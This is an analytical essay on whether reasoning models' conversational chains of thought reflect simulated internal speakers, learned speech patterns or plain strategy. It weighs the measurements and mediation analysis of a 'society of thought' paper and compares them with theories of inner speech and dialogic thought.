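# Do Reasoning Models Hold a Group Discussion with Themselves? Three Readings of Conversational Chains of Thought and the Evidence for Each

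## Reasoning traces and three ways to read them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, as OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B do. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, often reads like several people discussing a problem, proposing ideas, raising objections and answering each other's questions. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) named this pattern "society of thought" in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They found it far more often in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning training, and argued that it helps explain why reasoning models do better on hard problems. The style of the text does not establish whether anything like a discussion happens inside the model.

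Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that Kim and colleagues used in their training experiments, makes a convenient example. The solver gets a few numbers and a target, and may add, subtract, multiply and divide. Each number may serve only once, and in the usual version some may stay unused. Take the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 25 and the target 143. An invented trace in flat working might run:

> 25 × 4 = 100. 7 × 8 = 56. 100 + 56 = 156. 156 − 143 = 13. Not a solution. 25 × 7 = 175. 175 − 143 = 32. 4 × 8 = 32. 25 × 7 − 4 × 8 = 143. Solution.

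And here is an equally invented trace in the manner of a reasoning model:

> Let's start with 25 × 4, that's 100. Then 7 × 8 is 56, so we get 156. Wait, that can't be right, we're 13 over. Maybe we can try 25 × 7 first? That's 175, which is 32 too much. Can we make 32 out of 4 and 8? Yes, 4 × 8. So 25 × 7 − 4 × 8 = 143.

Both versions contain the same sums in the same order. Both check a result against the target, give up a failed attempt, and work back from the gap of 32 to the numbers still available. The second adds an objection, a suggestion, a question and its answer, and the word "we". It can easily be read as two people talking, one quick and one careful.

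For this to be a discussion, at least three conditions would have to hold. The model's internal activity would have to differ between the speaker who proposes 25 × 4 and the one who objects, beyond the difference in their words. That difference would have to last, so that an objector who comes back twenty lines later is in some respect the same objector. It would also have to affect what the model writes, so that removing it would change or stop the objections. A person who mutters "wait, that can't be right" over a tax return need not meet any of these conditions, and we don't take the remark as evidence of a second person.

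### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, the user's problem included, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. In symbols, the probability of a whole trace is a product of such steps:

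p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given". (The problem itself, which stands before x₁, is left out to keep the line short.)

As an example with made-up probabilities, suppose the text so far ends with "so we get 156." and the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and "So" a probability of 0.2. If the model samples "Wait", that word becomes part of the input to the next calculation, and a correction becomes much more likely because corrections usually follow "Wait" in human writing. If it samples "So", it may continue to a wrong answer. The trace is therefore part of the working as well as a record of it, and its wording can change the solution.

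The same mechanism limits what a "speaker" could be. One fixed set of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, produces every token, including those in the objection. In the standard design, later steps can look up internal results from earlier steps, but the weights and the text so far fully determine those results. A speaker that lasts through a trace would therefore have to be something the model can reconstruct from the text alone. Such speakers could still be distinct, just as a reader of a novel can work out from the page who is talking and keep the characters well apart.

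### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers build these models in stages, and each stage offers a possible origin for the conversational manner.

A reasoning model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. That text includes textbooks and worked solutions, as well as forum threads, interviews, plays and transcripts of lessons. So a base model can continue a quarrel or imitate someone thinking aloud before anyone has trained it to reason.

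An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests. The main method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. Training reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens of each example. The model learns whatever the examples contain, including their tone, so a model trained on examples full of "Wait" learns to write "Wait" too.

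Reasoning models learn to work as they do largely through reinforcement learning. The model gets problems without worked solutions and writes several attempts at each. A checker compares the final answers with the known result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. If a model makes eight attempts at a Countdown puzzle and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each attempt is weighted by its reward minus this average, which is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for a success and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for a failure.

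The training update applies to every token in the attempt, so a "Wait" that saved the solution gets the same credit as a "Hmm" that did nothing. Over many thousands of problems, the useless phrases should more or less cancel out, since they appear in failures as often as in successes, while phrases that tend to come before success become more common. Conversational behaviour can therefore increase without being rewarded directly. Kim and colleagues rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting, which required the model to put its working between two markers, and they report that conversational behaviour still increased. Developers of large models often combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on example traces, which makes it harder to tell where a given habit came from.

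Kim and colleagues compare each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model built from the same base. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 both descend from DeepSeek-V3-base, and QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct both descend from Qwen-2.5-32B. This helps a little in explaining differences within each pair, which should come from training after the shared base model.

Distillation is a cheaper way to get a reasoning model. A large model writes many traces, and developers fine-tune a smaller model on them with supervised learning. The small model learns to write similar text, but it may not produce that text in the same way. This matters because Kim and colleagues intervened on the internal activity of a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1 itself.

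### Looking at the text and looking inside

The two main ways to study reasoning traces are to count features of the text and to examine and alter the model's internal computations as it writes.

An LLM judge usually does the counting. This is a second language model that reads a trace and labels it using a set of definitions. Kim and colleagues used a judge to identify four conversational behaviours: question-answering, perspective shift, conflict of perspectives and reconciliation. In the second Countdown trace, a judge would surely mark question-answering ("Can we make 32 out of 4 and 8? Yes") and probably a perspective shift at "Maybe we can try". It should find neither in the flat trace. A separate list of cognitive behaviours covers problem-solving strategies: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. A judge using that list should find much the same in both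 traces. The pair is artificial. In real traces, conversational wording and these strategies tend to occur together, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting them. A judge can also count "perspectives", the distinct voices it identifies in a trace. This count describes the judge's reading of the text and gives no information about entities inside the model that wrote it.

The inside of the model consists of numbers. At every token and in every layer of the network, the model calculates a list of several thousand values, which one can treat as a point, or vector, in a space with that many dimensions. Single values rarely mean anything to a human reader, because the model spreads each piece of information over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for sorting this out. It is a small separate network, trained to rebuild each vector h as a weighted sum of directions from a long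 list:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each of the directions d₁ to dₘ is a feature, and there are usually far more of them than h has dimensions. The weights f₁ to fₘ measure how active each feature is at that moment, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity, so nearly all the weights are zero for any one token.

Features don come with names, so a person or, often, another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label that seems to fit them. A feature that responds to "Oh!" and "Wait" might be labeled "surprise in conversation", but it might instead be responding to informal style, to the moment after an error is discovered, or just to those particular words. The passages alone are not enough to tell which, so a label is best treated as a hypothesis.

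Researchers use steering to test what a feature does. While the model writes, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to its internal activity, so that h becomes h + αd, and watch how the output changes. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. For example, when Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation. Steering provides causal evidence because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. It can still be unclear what the direction represents when the model runs normally, especially if steering changes several things at once. Kim and colleagues steered a feature that they associate with expressions of surprise in conversation, and report that accuracy improved.

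### Three readings

In the second trace, the model reaches 156 and then writes "Wait, that can't be right". There are at least three explanations for this.

On the simulated-speakers reading, the model has formed internal representations of reasoners with different roles, such as one who proposes ideas and one who doubts them. These representations become active in turn, and their exchange produces the trace. The model writes "Wait" when the doubter's representation is active, because a sceptic would object at that point. If this is right, the trace resembles a discussion because the process that generated it was structured like one.

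On the speech-pattern reading, the model has learned that certain phrases tend to lead to correct answers, and it repeats them without needing to simulate a speaker who has doubts. "Wait" works because the text that usually follows it is a correction, and reinforcement learning has made the word more frequent for that reason. The trace sounds conversational only because its phrases come from human conversation and from people thinking aloud.

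On the strategy reading, the model decides what to do before it puts the decision into words. It represents internally that 156 misses the target and that another product is worth trying. It then has to express this in a single stream of text, and human language already has a common way to drop one idea and take up another, as in "Wait … maybe we can try". The resemblance to dialogue comes from this wording, since "Not a solution. 25 × 7 = 175" would have expressed the same decision.

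The speech-pattern and strategy readings disagree largely about whether a phrase such as "Wait" comes before or after the model's decision to correct itself. If the phrase prompts the correction, a model that is not allowed to write "Wait" should make fewer corrections. If the phrase only expresses a decision the model has already reached, the model should still make the correction, in plainer words. Only the simulated-speakers reading requires persistent internal states that belong to one speaker rather than another. All three readings are compatible with the second Countdown trace, so collecting more traces of the same sort would not decide between them. Other readings are also possible.

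### A claim about the text and a claim about the process

"The model holds a discussion with itself" can mean that the text of the trace has the form of a discussion, with questions, objections and replies. Anyone who has the trace and a definition of discussion can check this. The sentence can also mean that the process that produced the trace was a discussion, but the trace alone is not enough to establish that.

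The form of a text need not match the process that produced it. A playwright working alone can write a quarrel between sisters, and a committee's secretary can reduce two hours of real quarrelling to "The committee adopted option B". Similarly, a model could in principle hold something like an internal exchange and still write the flat Countdown trace, though there would be little reason to suspect it.

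Kim and colleagues make both types of claim, sometimes in the same terms. Their definition of a society of thought is mostly about text. They define it as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives", and they add that the exchange serves to make the ideas more diverse. But in their abstract they make claims about a process, attributing better reasoning to "the implicit simulation of complex, multi-agent-like interactions" and to debate among "internal cognitive perspectives". The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, omits the word "implicit" but keeps the internal perspectives. Kim and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a model simulates a group discussion directly or simulates a single mind that imagines one. Both options involve simulating a discussion, so their agnosticism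 does not extend to the speech-pattern and strategy readings.

Another claim, which falls between these two and is easily confused with either, is that the conversational form of the text helps the model reach correct answers. This could be true even if there are no speakers inside the model. Every token becomes input for the next step, so the word "Wait" in the text may be enough to help. Evidence that conversational traces improve accuracy would therefore show that the form is useful, but not what produced it.

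The three readings do not always conflict. A large model might represent distinct roles while a small one distilled from it has picked up only the phrases. Within one trace, "Wait" could be a habit in one line and express a real change of plan in another. Reinforcement learning might favour a phrase because it triggers a useful strategy, in which case the speech-pattern and strategy readings would both be partly right. Kim and colleagues suggest that verification and backtracking "may be realized through the conversation of simulated personas", which would make the speakers the means by which the strategy works. The readings do conflict over a single passage from a single model, where states specific to a speaker either helped to produce an objection or did not.

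None of the readings is about consciousness. Saying that a model represents a doubter means that its internal activity carries information about a doubter and that its output depends on that information. Models represent the language of a text or the mood of a character in a story in the same sense. The simulated-speakers reading could be completely correct without settling whether the model, or anything in it, has experiences.

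## What has been measured in the traces

Kim and colleagues looked for the form of a discussion in the text of 49,572 reasoning traces, produced by six models that each answered the same 8,262 problems. The problems came from six collections that developers commonly use to test models, and ranged from true-or-false logic expressions to graduate-level chemistry. Two of the models were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The other four were instruction-tuned: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion weights. Instruction-tuned models don't normally write working notes, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step between two markers before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM judge, then counted the behaviours in each trace.

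### The gap within each pair

Reasoning models write long traces, and long traces contain more of almost everything. Some problems also invite more back-and-forth than others. Kim and colleagues dealt with both by fitting a regression for each behaviour. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

Yᵢⱼ = βₘ + γ · log(lengthᵢⱼ) + μᵢ + error

Y is 1 if trace j on problem i shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The term μᵢ takes a separate value for each problem, so models are compared only on the same problem. The γ term adjusts for the number of words. The coefficient βₘ is the remaining gap between model m and its partner. A value of 0.345 means that, for the same problem and length, the behaviour is 34.5 percentage points more likely in the reasoning model's trace.

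| Behaviour or role | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +0.345 | +0.459 |
| Perspective shift | +0.213 | +0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +0.012 (not significant) | +0.293 |
| Reconciliation | +0.191 | +0.344 |
| Asking | +0.189 | +0.200 |
| Giving | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Negative emotional roles | +0.162 | +0.450 |
| Positive emotional roles | +0.278 | +0.312 |

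Most of these gaps are large, and the sample is big enough that chance can't explain them. Model size doesn't explain them either, because the behaviours were rare in all four instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Conflict is the exception. Kim and colleagues give a conflict coefficient for QwQ-32B in their main text, but the one for R1 appears only in a supplementary table. It is 0.012 (95% CI −0.003 to 0.027, p = 0.127), so at equal length, R1's traces are not detectably more likely than V3's to contain repeated objections. This is a problem for the idea of a society of thought, because objections do more than anything else to make a trace read like an argument between people. Most of the examples in the paper also come from R1.

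The length adjustment may be partly responsible. Objections to earlier work make a trace longer, so comparing traces of equal length can hide a real difference. Dropping the adjustment would be worse, because a model could then appear conversational just because its traces are long. The adjustment also has few traces of similar length to compare when nearly all of one model's traces are longer than those of the model it is compared with. The result then depends on the assumption that the probability rises linearly with the logarithm of length, at the same rate for all six models.

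The last four rows of the table use a scheme that Robert Bales published in 1950 for coding what people do in small groups. Kim and colleagues merge its twelve roles into asking, giving, negative emotional and positive emotional roles. The reasoning models both ask and give, while the instruction-tuned models mostly give. But the definitions of the emotional roles require less emotion than their names suggest. "Shows tension" includes expressing uncertainty, and in one chemistry trace the judge recorded tension where R1 wrote that a compound's name "might be a misnomer". The judge also sometimes attributed emotion in the task's text to the reasoner. When the task was to rewrite the user's sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge recorded antagonism at least four times for passages that contained little more than a candidate rewrite, such as "I hurled my hatred into the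 fiery blaze."

Kim and colleagues also measured reciprocity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of traces containing both of two roles divided by the number containing at least one. For asking and giving, the gaps are 0.222 for R1 and 0.284 for QwQ-32B. If nearly every trace includes giving information, as the tiny gaps in giving suggest, this index is close to the share of traces that include asking, and it adds little. For positive and negative roles, the gaps are 0.189 and 0.200. These gaps and their confidence intervals are identical to those reported for asking, possibly because of a copying error.

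### Harder problems

R1's traces are more conversational on harder problems. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty by a judge's rating from 1 to 7 and by how many of four instruction-tuned models got the problem wrong. The two measures agree moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.526. The average trace has 7.14 perspective shifts and 6.57 conflicts on the hardest science questions (GPQA Diamond), compared with 1.46 and 0.50 on true-or-false logic expressions.

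The number of conflicts rises less steadily with difficulty than these extremes suggest. A set of logical deduction puzzles received the lowest difficulty rating, 1.08, yet traces on it average 3.12 conflicts, nearly as many as the 3.23 for competition probability problems, which were rated 4.13. These averages are also not adjusted for trace length, and harder problems presumably get longer traces.

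Kim and colleagues take the link between conversational structure and problem difficulty as a sign that the structure is more than style. They may be right, but the link doesn't favour simulated speakers over the other two readings. Harder problems offer more chances to make a mistake, notice it and start again, so "Wait" will appear more often whether it comes from a simulated doubter, a verbal habit or a strategy.

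### Voices, personalities and expertise

The four conversational behaviours don't measure how many perspectives a trace contains, so Kim and colleagues also had the judge count the distinct voices it found in each trace. The judge then answered a ten-item personality questionnaire on behalf of each voice, briefly described that voice's expertise, and assigned every stretch of text to one of the voices. The averages, estimated from a chart, are about three voices for the reasoning models and one and a half for the others.

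In R1's trace on a problem in organic chemistry, the judge found five voices: a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions, a "visualizer" who struggles with molecular structures, a critical verifier and a pragmatist. In R1's trace on the sentence about hatred it found seven. V3's traces on the same two problems got one voice each. (The printed profile of V3's voice in the chemistry trace describes an expert in creative writing, and matches the profile for the rewriting task word for word. Presumably someone pasted it into the wrong place.)

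The questionnaire covers the "Big Five" traits of personality psychology, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each voice gets a score from 1 to 5 on each trait, and the diversity of a trace on trait j is the standard deviation across its N voices:

Pⱼ = √( (1/N) · Σᵢ (vᵢⱼ − v̄ⱼ)² )

where vᵢⱼ is the score of voice i and v̄ⱼ is the mean. In the chemistry trace, the five voices score 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3 on agreeableness. The mean is 3, the squared deviations add up to 6, and the diversity is √(6/5), or about 1.1. A trace with one voice has a diversity of zero by definition. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of voices, and still found more diversity in the reasoning models. The largest gaps were in neuroticism (0.567 for R1 and 0.825 for QwQ-32B) and agreeableness (0.297 and 0.490), with smaller ones in extraversion and openness.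 Conscientiousness went the other way, at −0.291 and −0.402, because nearly all the voices came out as diligent.

To measure how varied the expertise was, they turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far the descriptions in a trace lay from their common centre. The reasoning models again scored higher, by 0.179 for R1 and 0.250 for QwQ-32B.

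Kim and colleagues then looked for the same diversity in a model's activations. They fed finished traces from four of the models into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features became active. R1's traces activated a wider range of features with labels related to personality or expertise. Because these activations come from Llama processing R1's text, they are another measurement of the text, not of R1's internal workings. The result may also depend on length, since a longer text has more opportunities to activate any given feature.

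### How reliable is the judge?

All of these results except the last depend on the judge's labels. Kim and colleagues compared the judge with a human rater and with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none. Agreement with the human rater was 0.864 for conflict, 0.737 for perspective shift, 0.664 for reconciliation and 0.634 for question-answering. Agreement with GPT-5.2 was higher, between 0.804 and 0.912.

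These agreement figures are respectable for such loosely defined events. They are probably slightly inflated, because traces vary a lot in length and two raters will easily agree that a long trace contains more of everything than a short one. Agreement also shows only that raters apply a definition in the same way. They could agree on many conflicts between perspectives simply because the definition counts every correction as one.

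Kim and colleagues tested how well the judge counts voices on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with two to eight participants, after removing the speaker labels and merging each transcript into one block of text. The rank correlation between the judge's estimates and the true values was 0.86 for the number of speakers and 0.89 for the number of turns. The judge assigned 82% of tokens to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Weighted by how often it found two, three or more voices in the models' traces, the average is 73%. The diversity of expertise it inferred correlated at 0.55 with the diversity in the participants' real biographies.

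So the judge can separate voices when several people are speaking. For reasoning traces, the open question is how often it finds several voices in text with a single source. Every debate had at least two speakers, so the debates couldn't test this. A rank correlation also wouldn't reveal a general tendency to overcount, because a judge that added two speakers to every debate would still put the debates in perfect order and score 1.

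A better control would be text in which one person argues with themselves, such as a philosophical essay full of objections and replies, or a transcript of a student thinking aloud over a proof. Kim and colleagues mention only the debates when they describe their validation. V3's traces give some reassurance, since the judge found a single voice in them. But those traces also contain few of the words the judge was instructed to look for.

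In their prompt for the judge, Kim and colleagues define a perspective as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role". The possible signs they list include the words "but", "wait", "actually" and "let me check", a move from calculation to verification or error correction, and a move from one subproblem to another. They told the judge to treat "each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives". A trace containing a calculation followed by a check therefore fits the description of two perspectives, whoever or whatever wrote it. Reasoning models check their work more, so they would score higher on this count even if nothing in the trace resembled a second person.

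The personality scores have the weakest support. The debates came with biographies, which allowed a check on expertise, but Kim and colleagues describe no comparable check on personality. The scores also partly repeat the criteria for picking out a voice. One questionnaire item is whether the voice "tends to find fault with others". A voice that the judge picked out because it corrects errors will score high on that item, and so low on agreeableness. The critical verifier in the chemistry trace scored 1 out of 5 on agreeableness, the lowest possible score. That score reasonably describes what the verifier's passages do, but calling it a personality adds no information beyond the fact that those passages correct errors.

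### Two lists that overlap

Kim and colleagues treat conversational and cognitive behaviours as separate and study how they relate, but their definitions make that hard.

A perspective shift is a move to "a different idea, viewpoint, assumption, or approach, as in conversations". In backtracking, the model sees that a path won't work and goes back to try a different approach. Any backtracking that announces its new approach is therefore also a perspective shift, unless the judge interprets "as in conversations" to exclude it. Conflict of perspectives includes "correction", and one of its examples is "Wait, that can't be right", which is often how a model words the result of a check. The examples of question-answering include "Let's try X...? This gives us Y", which describes trial and error as much as conversation.

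Kim and colleagues print an annotated trace from a small model that they trained on Countdown. It opens with a numbered list of four failed sums, each followed by a remark like "This does not equal 14." The judge recorded the expected four verifications for this list, but also four instances each of question-answering, perspective shift and conflict, although the list doesn't read like an argument. A judge that applies labels this generously might also count the flat Countdown trace from the previous section, with its "Not a solution", as conversational.

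The judge can record a conflict in a trace where it found only one perspective. In V3's trace on the sentence about hatred, it counted one voice but also two perspective shifts, a conflict, and a reconciliation. The trace goes through some synonyms, describes "burning fire" as redundant, and ends with the choice of "flames".

The two lists sometimes give different results. One passage of R1's chemistry trace, a string of hedged recollections joined by "but", was scored as having five conflicts and no cognitive behaviours. This may reflect a gap in the cognitive list. Kim and colleagues took the prompt for it from earlier work, and its examples of verification are about numbers ("Since 25 is not equal to 22"). Verification there means comparing a result with a known target, as in Countdown, but a chemistry question doesn't provide one. So on most of the 8,262 problems, a model can check its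 work in ways that count as behaviours on the conversational list but not on the cognitive one.

### The accuracy advantage

The reasoning models also get more answers right, and Kim and colleagues estimated how much of this advantage runs through conversational behaviour. Their method was a mediation analysis, which splits the association between a cause and an outcome into paths through intermediate variables. Let R be 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for an instruction-tuned one, let S stand for the conversational behaviours and Bales roles (the "social" behaviours), and let C stand for the cognitive behaviours. In simplified form they fitted three equations together:

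S = λR + error

C = φR + ψS + error

accuracy = βR + δS + θC + error

The path through social behaviour alone is λ × δ. For example, if reasoning models show two more social behaviours per trace, and each is associated with 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, this path contributes 2 × 0.035 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The path through cognitive behaviour alone is φ × θ. The path through both, where social behaviour encourages cognitive behaviour, which then helps accuracy, is λ × ψ × θ. β is the remaining effect that the listed behaviours don't account for.

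Kim and colleagues report 0.07 for the social path, 0.01 for the path from social through cognitive behaviour, about zero for the cognitive path, and 0.06 for the remainder. They define the total as the sum of these four paths and report it as 0.26, but the four values add up to 0.14, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

It is therefore unclear what share of the advantage the analysis assigns to social behaviour. The two social paths make up 0.08, which is 31% of the stated total and 57% of the sum. Kim and colleagues put the share at "more than 20%" in their chart caption and "over 60%" in an abstract on Google Research's website. In the abstract on the ICML 2026 website, they say that these behaviours together account for the advantage, but give no percentage. They may be describing different versions of the analysis, but no single figure deserves much weight on its own.

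Even consistent figures would not establish cause, because the method assumes the direction of each effect and estimates only its size. In the equations above, social behaviour influences cognitive behaviour and never the reverse. On the strategy reading, the influence should run the other way, because the model finds an error first and then writes "Wait". Both counts come from the same finished trace, so the data fit either order. Training could also have improved something that neither list covers, such as arithmetic or the recall of relevant facts, and made the traces more conversational at the same time. The analysis would then wrongly attribute the resulting gains to the conversation.

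The overlap between the lists is also a problem. When two variables partly measure the same thing, a regression tends to attribute the effect to whichever measures it better. On chemistry or logic problems that is probably the conversational list, for the reason given above. A cognitive path of zero therefore more likely means that much of the useful checking was counted as conversational than that checking one's work is useless unless it sounds like conversation. As printed, the equations also include trace length only where they predict accuracy, so the social path can pick up behaviour that reasoning models show more often just because they write more.

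Causal evidence has to come from interventions. Kim and colleagues steered a feature linked to surprise and, separately, fine-tuned small models on dialogues before reinforcement learning.

### One line of chemistry under three readings

Part of R1's chemistry problem is to work out how a compound containing a six-carbon ring reacts with sodium iodide. The trace first gives the product formed from a similar compound built on benzene, a particularly stable ring. It then continues, "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene," meaning that the benzene reaction may not apply because the ring is different.

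The judge assigned this line and the sentence after it to the critical verifier, and recorded one perspective shift, one conflict and one instance of backtracking. It recorded no verification and no disagreement, although Kim and colleagues quote the line in their main text to illustrate roles "such as disagreement". Later, the trace repeats nearly the same objection in nearly the same words, and there the judge recorded a disagreement and no backtracking. The sentences that follow the two objections differ, which may explain some of this, but the labels are not precise enough to support much argument about a single line.

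On the simulated-speakers reading, the model internally represents a sceptic, and the line is that sceptic's objection to the expert who recalled the benzene reaction. The label "conflict of perspectives" is then literally true. On the speech-pattern reading, "But here" often follows an analogy in textbooks and forum answers and usually introduces a difference between the two cases. The model writes the phrase out of habit, and doing so leads it to look for the difference. On the strategy reading, the model has already registered that the two rings don't match, and "But here" is the ordinary English way to introduce a mismatch. "Backtracking" would then be the better label, since "conflict" would describe only the wording.

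The simulated-speakers reading requires the sceptic to last through the trace, so it should be recognisable in the other passages attributed to it. The judge attributed to the same verifier a line that begins "But it's combined with two equivalents of the other diene". That line only repeats part of the question, and the judge found no conflict in it. Its most obvious similarity to the objection about benzene is the word "But", which was on the list of signs the judge had been told to look for.

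## The view that the model simulates several speakers

The case for simulated speakers starts from the text that base models learn to predict, much of which is argument. A forum thread about a physics problem may contain a confident wrong answer, a correction and an objection to the correction, each from a different person. To predict the next line well, a model has to track who is speaking, what that person has already claimed and what they would be likely to notice. By the end of this training, it can write as any participant in such an exchange, including the person who makes the mistake and the one who catches it.

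On this view, reinforcement learning then makes objections more common, because attempts in which someone objects to 156 succeed more often. The model doesn't have to learn checking from scratch, because it can already represent a person who checks and write exchanges in which that person catches an error.

In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the broadest version of the argument. They call every parameter of a language model "a compressed residue of communicative exchange" and conclude that models inherit social intelligence from people rather than abstract reasoning. They describe what happens inside a reasoning model as a "community conversation". James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the society-of-thought paper.

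Kim and colleagues also compare the voices in reasoning traces to human teams. Earlier research suggests that teams perform better when their members differ in extraversion and neuroticism, but worse when they differ in conscientiousness. The voices show the same pattern, varying in extraversion and neuroticism but being uniformly conscientious. This parallel would be stronger evidence if the personality scores were better validated and if, within a single model, the traces with this mix were also more accurate.

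The argument from training text establishes that the model can simulate several speakers, but not that it does so when it reasons. The same text also contains solutions in which one author checks their own work, and the reward could have favoured those. The word "we" is also weak evidence. Kim and colleagues read it, in the later traces of a small model trained on Countdown, as a sign that two personas recognise themselves as a group, but mathematicians also write "we get" in single-author papers.

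### Theories of thought as conversation

Kim and colleagues also draw on theories of human thought. These theories make different claims, and some support the idea of simulated speakers much better than others.

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), is the most developed. They distinguish inference, which is constant and mostly unconscious, from reasoning, in which a person is aware of an argument for a conclusion. They argue that listeners benefit from what others tell them but are wary of being misled. A speaker can still convince wary listeners by giving reasons they can check for themselves. Mercier and Sperber conclude that the main function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. This would explain why people are so good at finding support for what they already believe, since they need such support when they argue.

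A group can cope with this bias better than a lone reasoner can, because each member looks for flaws in the others' arguments. Mercier and Sperber cite evidence that people who reason about their own intuitions tend to rationalise them more than correct them. On this theory, then, a model that objects to its own sum is doing something people do poorly alone. A defender could answer that reinforcement learning rewards the right answer, not a successful defence of the first proposal, so a model is under less pressure to rationalise. That seems fair, but it concedes that part of the analogy fails. On this theory, human reasoning is argumentative because people have to persuade wary listeners, and nobody in a reasoning trace has to be persuaded.

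The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replied that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people later used it for reflective thinking and decision making. His reply helps the simulated-speakers reading by allowing a social skill to work well in private, but it also means that people can use such a skill without simulating other speakers. Mercier and Sperber themselves insist that the steps of an argument need not match the steps of the inference behind it. So even if their theory applied to models, it would not imply that a trace full of arguments came from a process of arguing.

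Kim and colleagues also draw on theories of the self. They credit Bakhtin with a "dialogic self" and Cooley and Mead with a "looking glass self", and take both to mean that thought is an internalised conversation. This treats some distinct ideas as one. Mikhail Bakhtin was a literary theorist, and the book they cite is about Dostoevsky's novels, in which he found independent voices that Dostoevsky never merges into a single view. The psychologist Hubert Hermans and his colleagues proposed the "dialogical self" in 1992. Charles Cooley's looking-glass self is mainly about self-image. People imagine how they appear to others and feel pride or shame at the judgement they expect.

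George Herbert Mead's account of thinking comes closest to what Kim and colleagues need. He held that children learn to take other people's attitudes towards their own conduct, and that thinking is an inner conversation of this kind. But the partner in that conversation is often a "generalized other", which represents the attitude of the whole community. A model that had learned to think this way might have one all-purpose critic, and would not obviously need the five separate voices that the judge found in R1's chemistry trace.

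The phrase "society of thought" echoes the title of Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, but the book gives the least support to the view that the model simulates several speakers. Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, called agents, none of which is intelligent alone. One agent might only grasp a toy block. Such agents don't hold opinions or argue in English, and a mind built from them could produce a plain monologue as easily as a dialogue. A neural network could therefore be a society in Minsky's sense without simulating any speakers.

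### One brain, several voices

Research on inner speech, the silent talk many people experience as they think, is a closer precedent, because one brain produces all the voices. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed that children first talk with other people and then internalise these dialogues as verbal thought. Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University, built on this to argue that adult inner speech should often keep the form of a dialogue. In questionnaires, more than 75% of students report inner speech of this kind.

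*The brain's conversation with itself* (Alderson-Day, Weis and colleagues, 2015), which Fernyhough co-wrote, compared brain activity during imagined dialogues and monologues. The study analysed scans from 19 people, after excluding two who had moved too much. Each participant imagined five dialogues, such as a job interview or a phone call to a relative, and five matched monologues, such as giving a presentation or leaving the relative a voicemail, for 45 seconds each. The dialogues produced more activity in a network across both hemispheres, and no region was significantly more active during the monologues.

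The researchers also considered two explanations for this difference. An inner dialogue might be an inner monologue plus the sound of a second voice, or it might require the brain to represent another person, with their own knowledge and intentions. To find out, they had the same participants work out what cartoon characters were trying to communicate, and looked for brain regions that both this task and inner dialogue engaged. They found one small cluster at the back of the right superior temporal gyrus, near an area that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's beliefs. The counterpart in a reasoning model would be an objection that engages the same internal states the model uses to represent what somebody else believes.

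This evidence is modest and comes from few participants. A third task was meant to show whether switching viewpoint alone could explain the result. Participants imagined, for example, a train from the outside, and either kept that view or alternated it with a view from the inside. Brain activity did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the task couldn't answer the question. *The ConDialInt Model*, a later paper on inner speech, objects that the dialogues used several voices and the monologues only one, which makes it impossible to isolate the shift of perspective. *Inner Speech*, a review of the field, warns that inner speech produced on instruction in a scanner may be quite unlike spontaneous inner speech.

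The instructions also told participants to imagine talking to a teacher or an interviewer. Even so, when a separate group of 20 people imagined the same dialogues, they rated their own voice as more vivid than the other person's (70 against 44 out of 100). Alderson-Day and colleagues give good reason to think that one brain can use its social abilities to produce both sides of a conversation, but they did not study people solving problems, who may not be imagining anyone.

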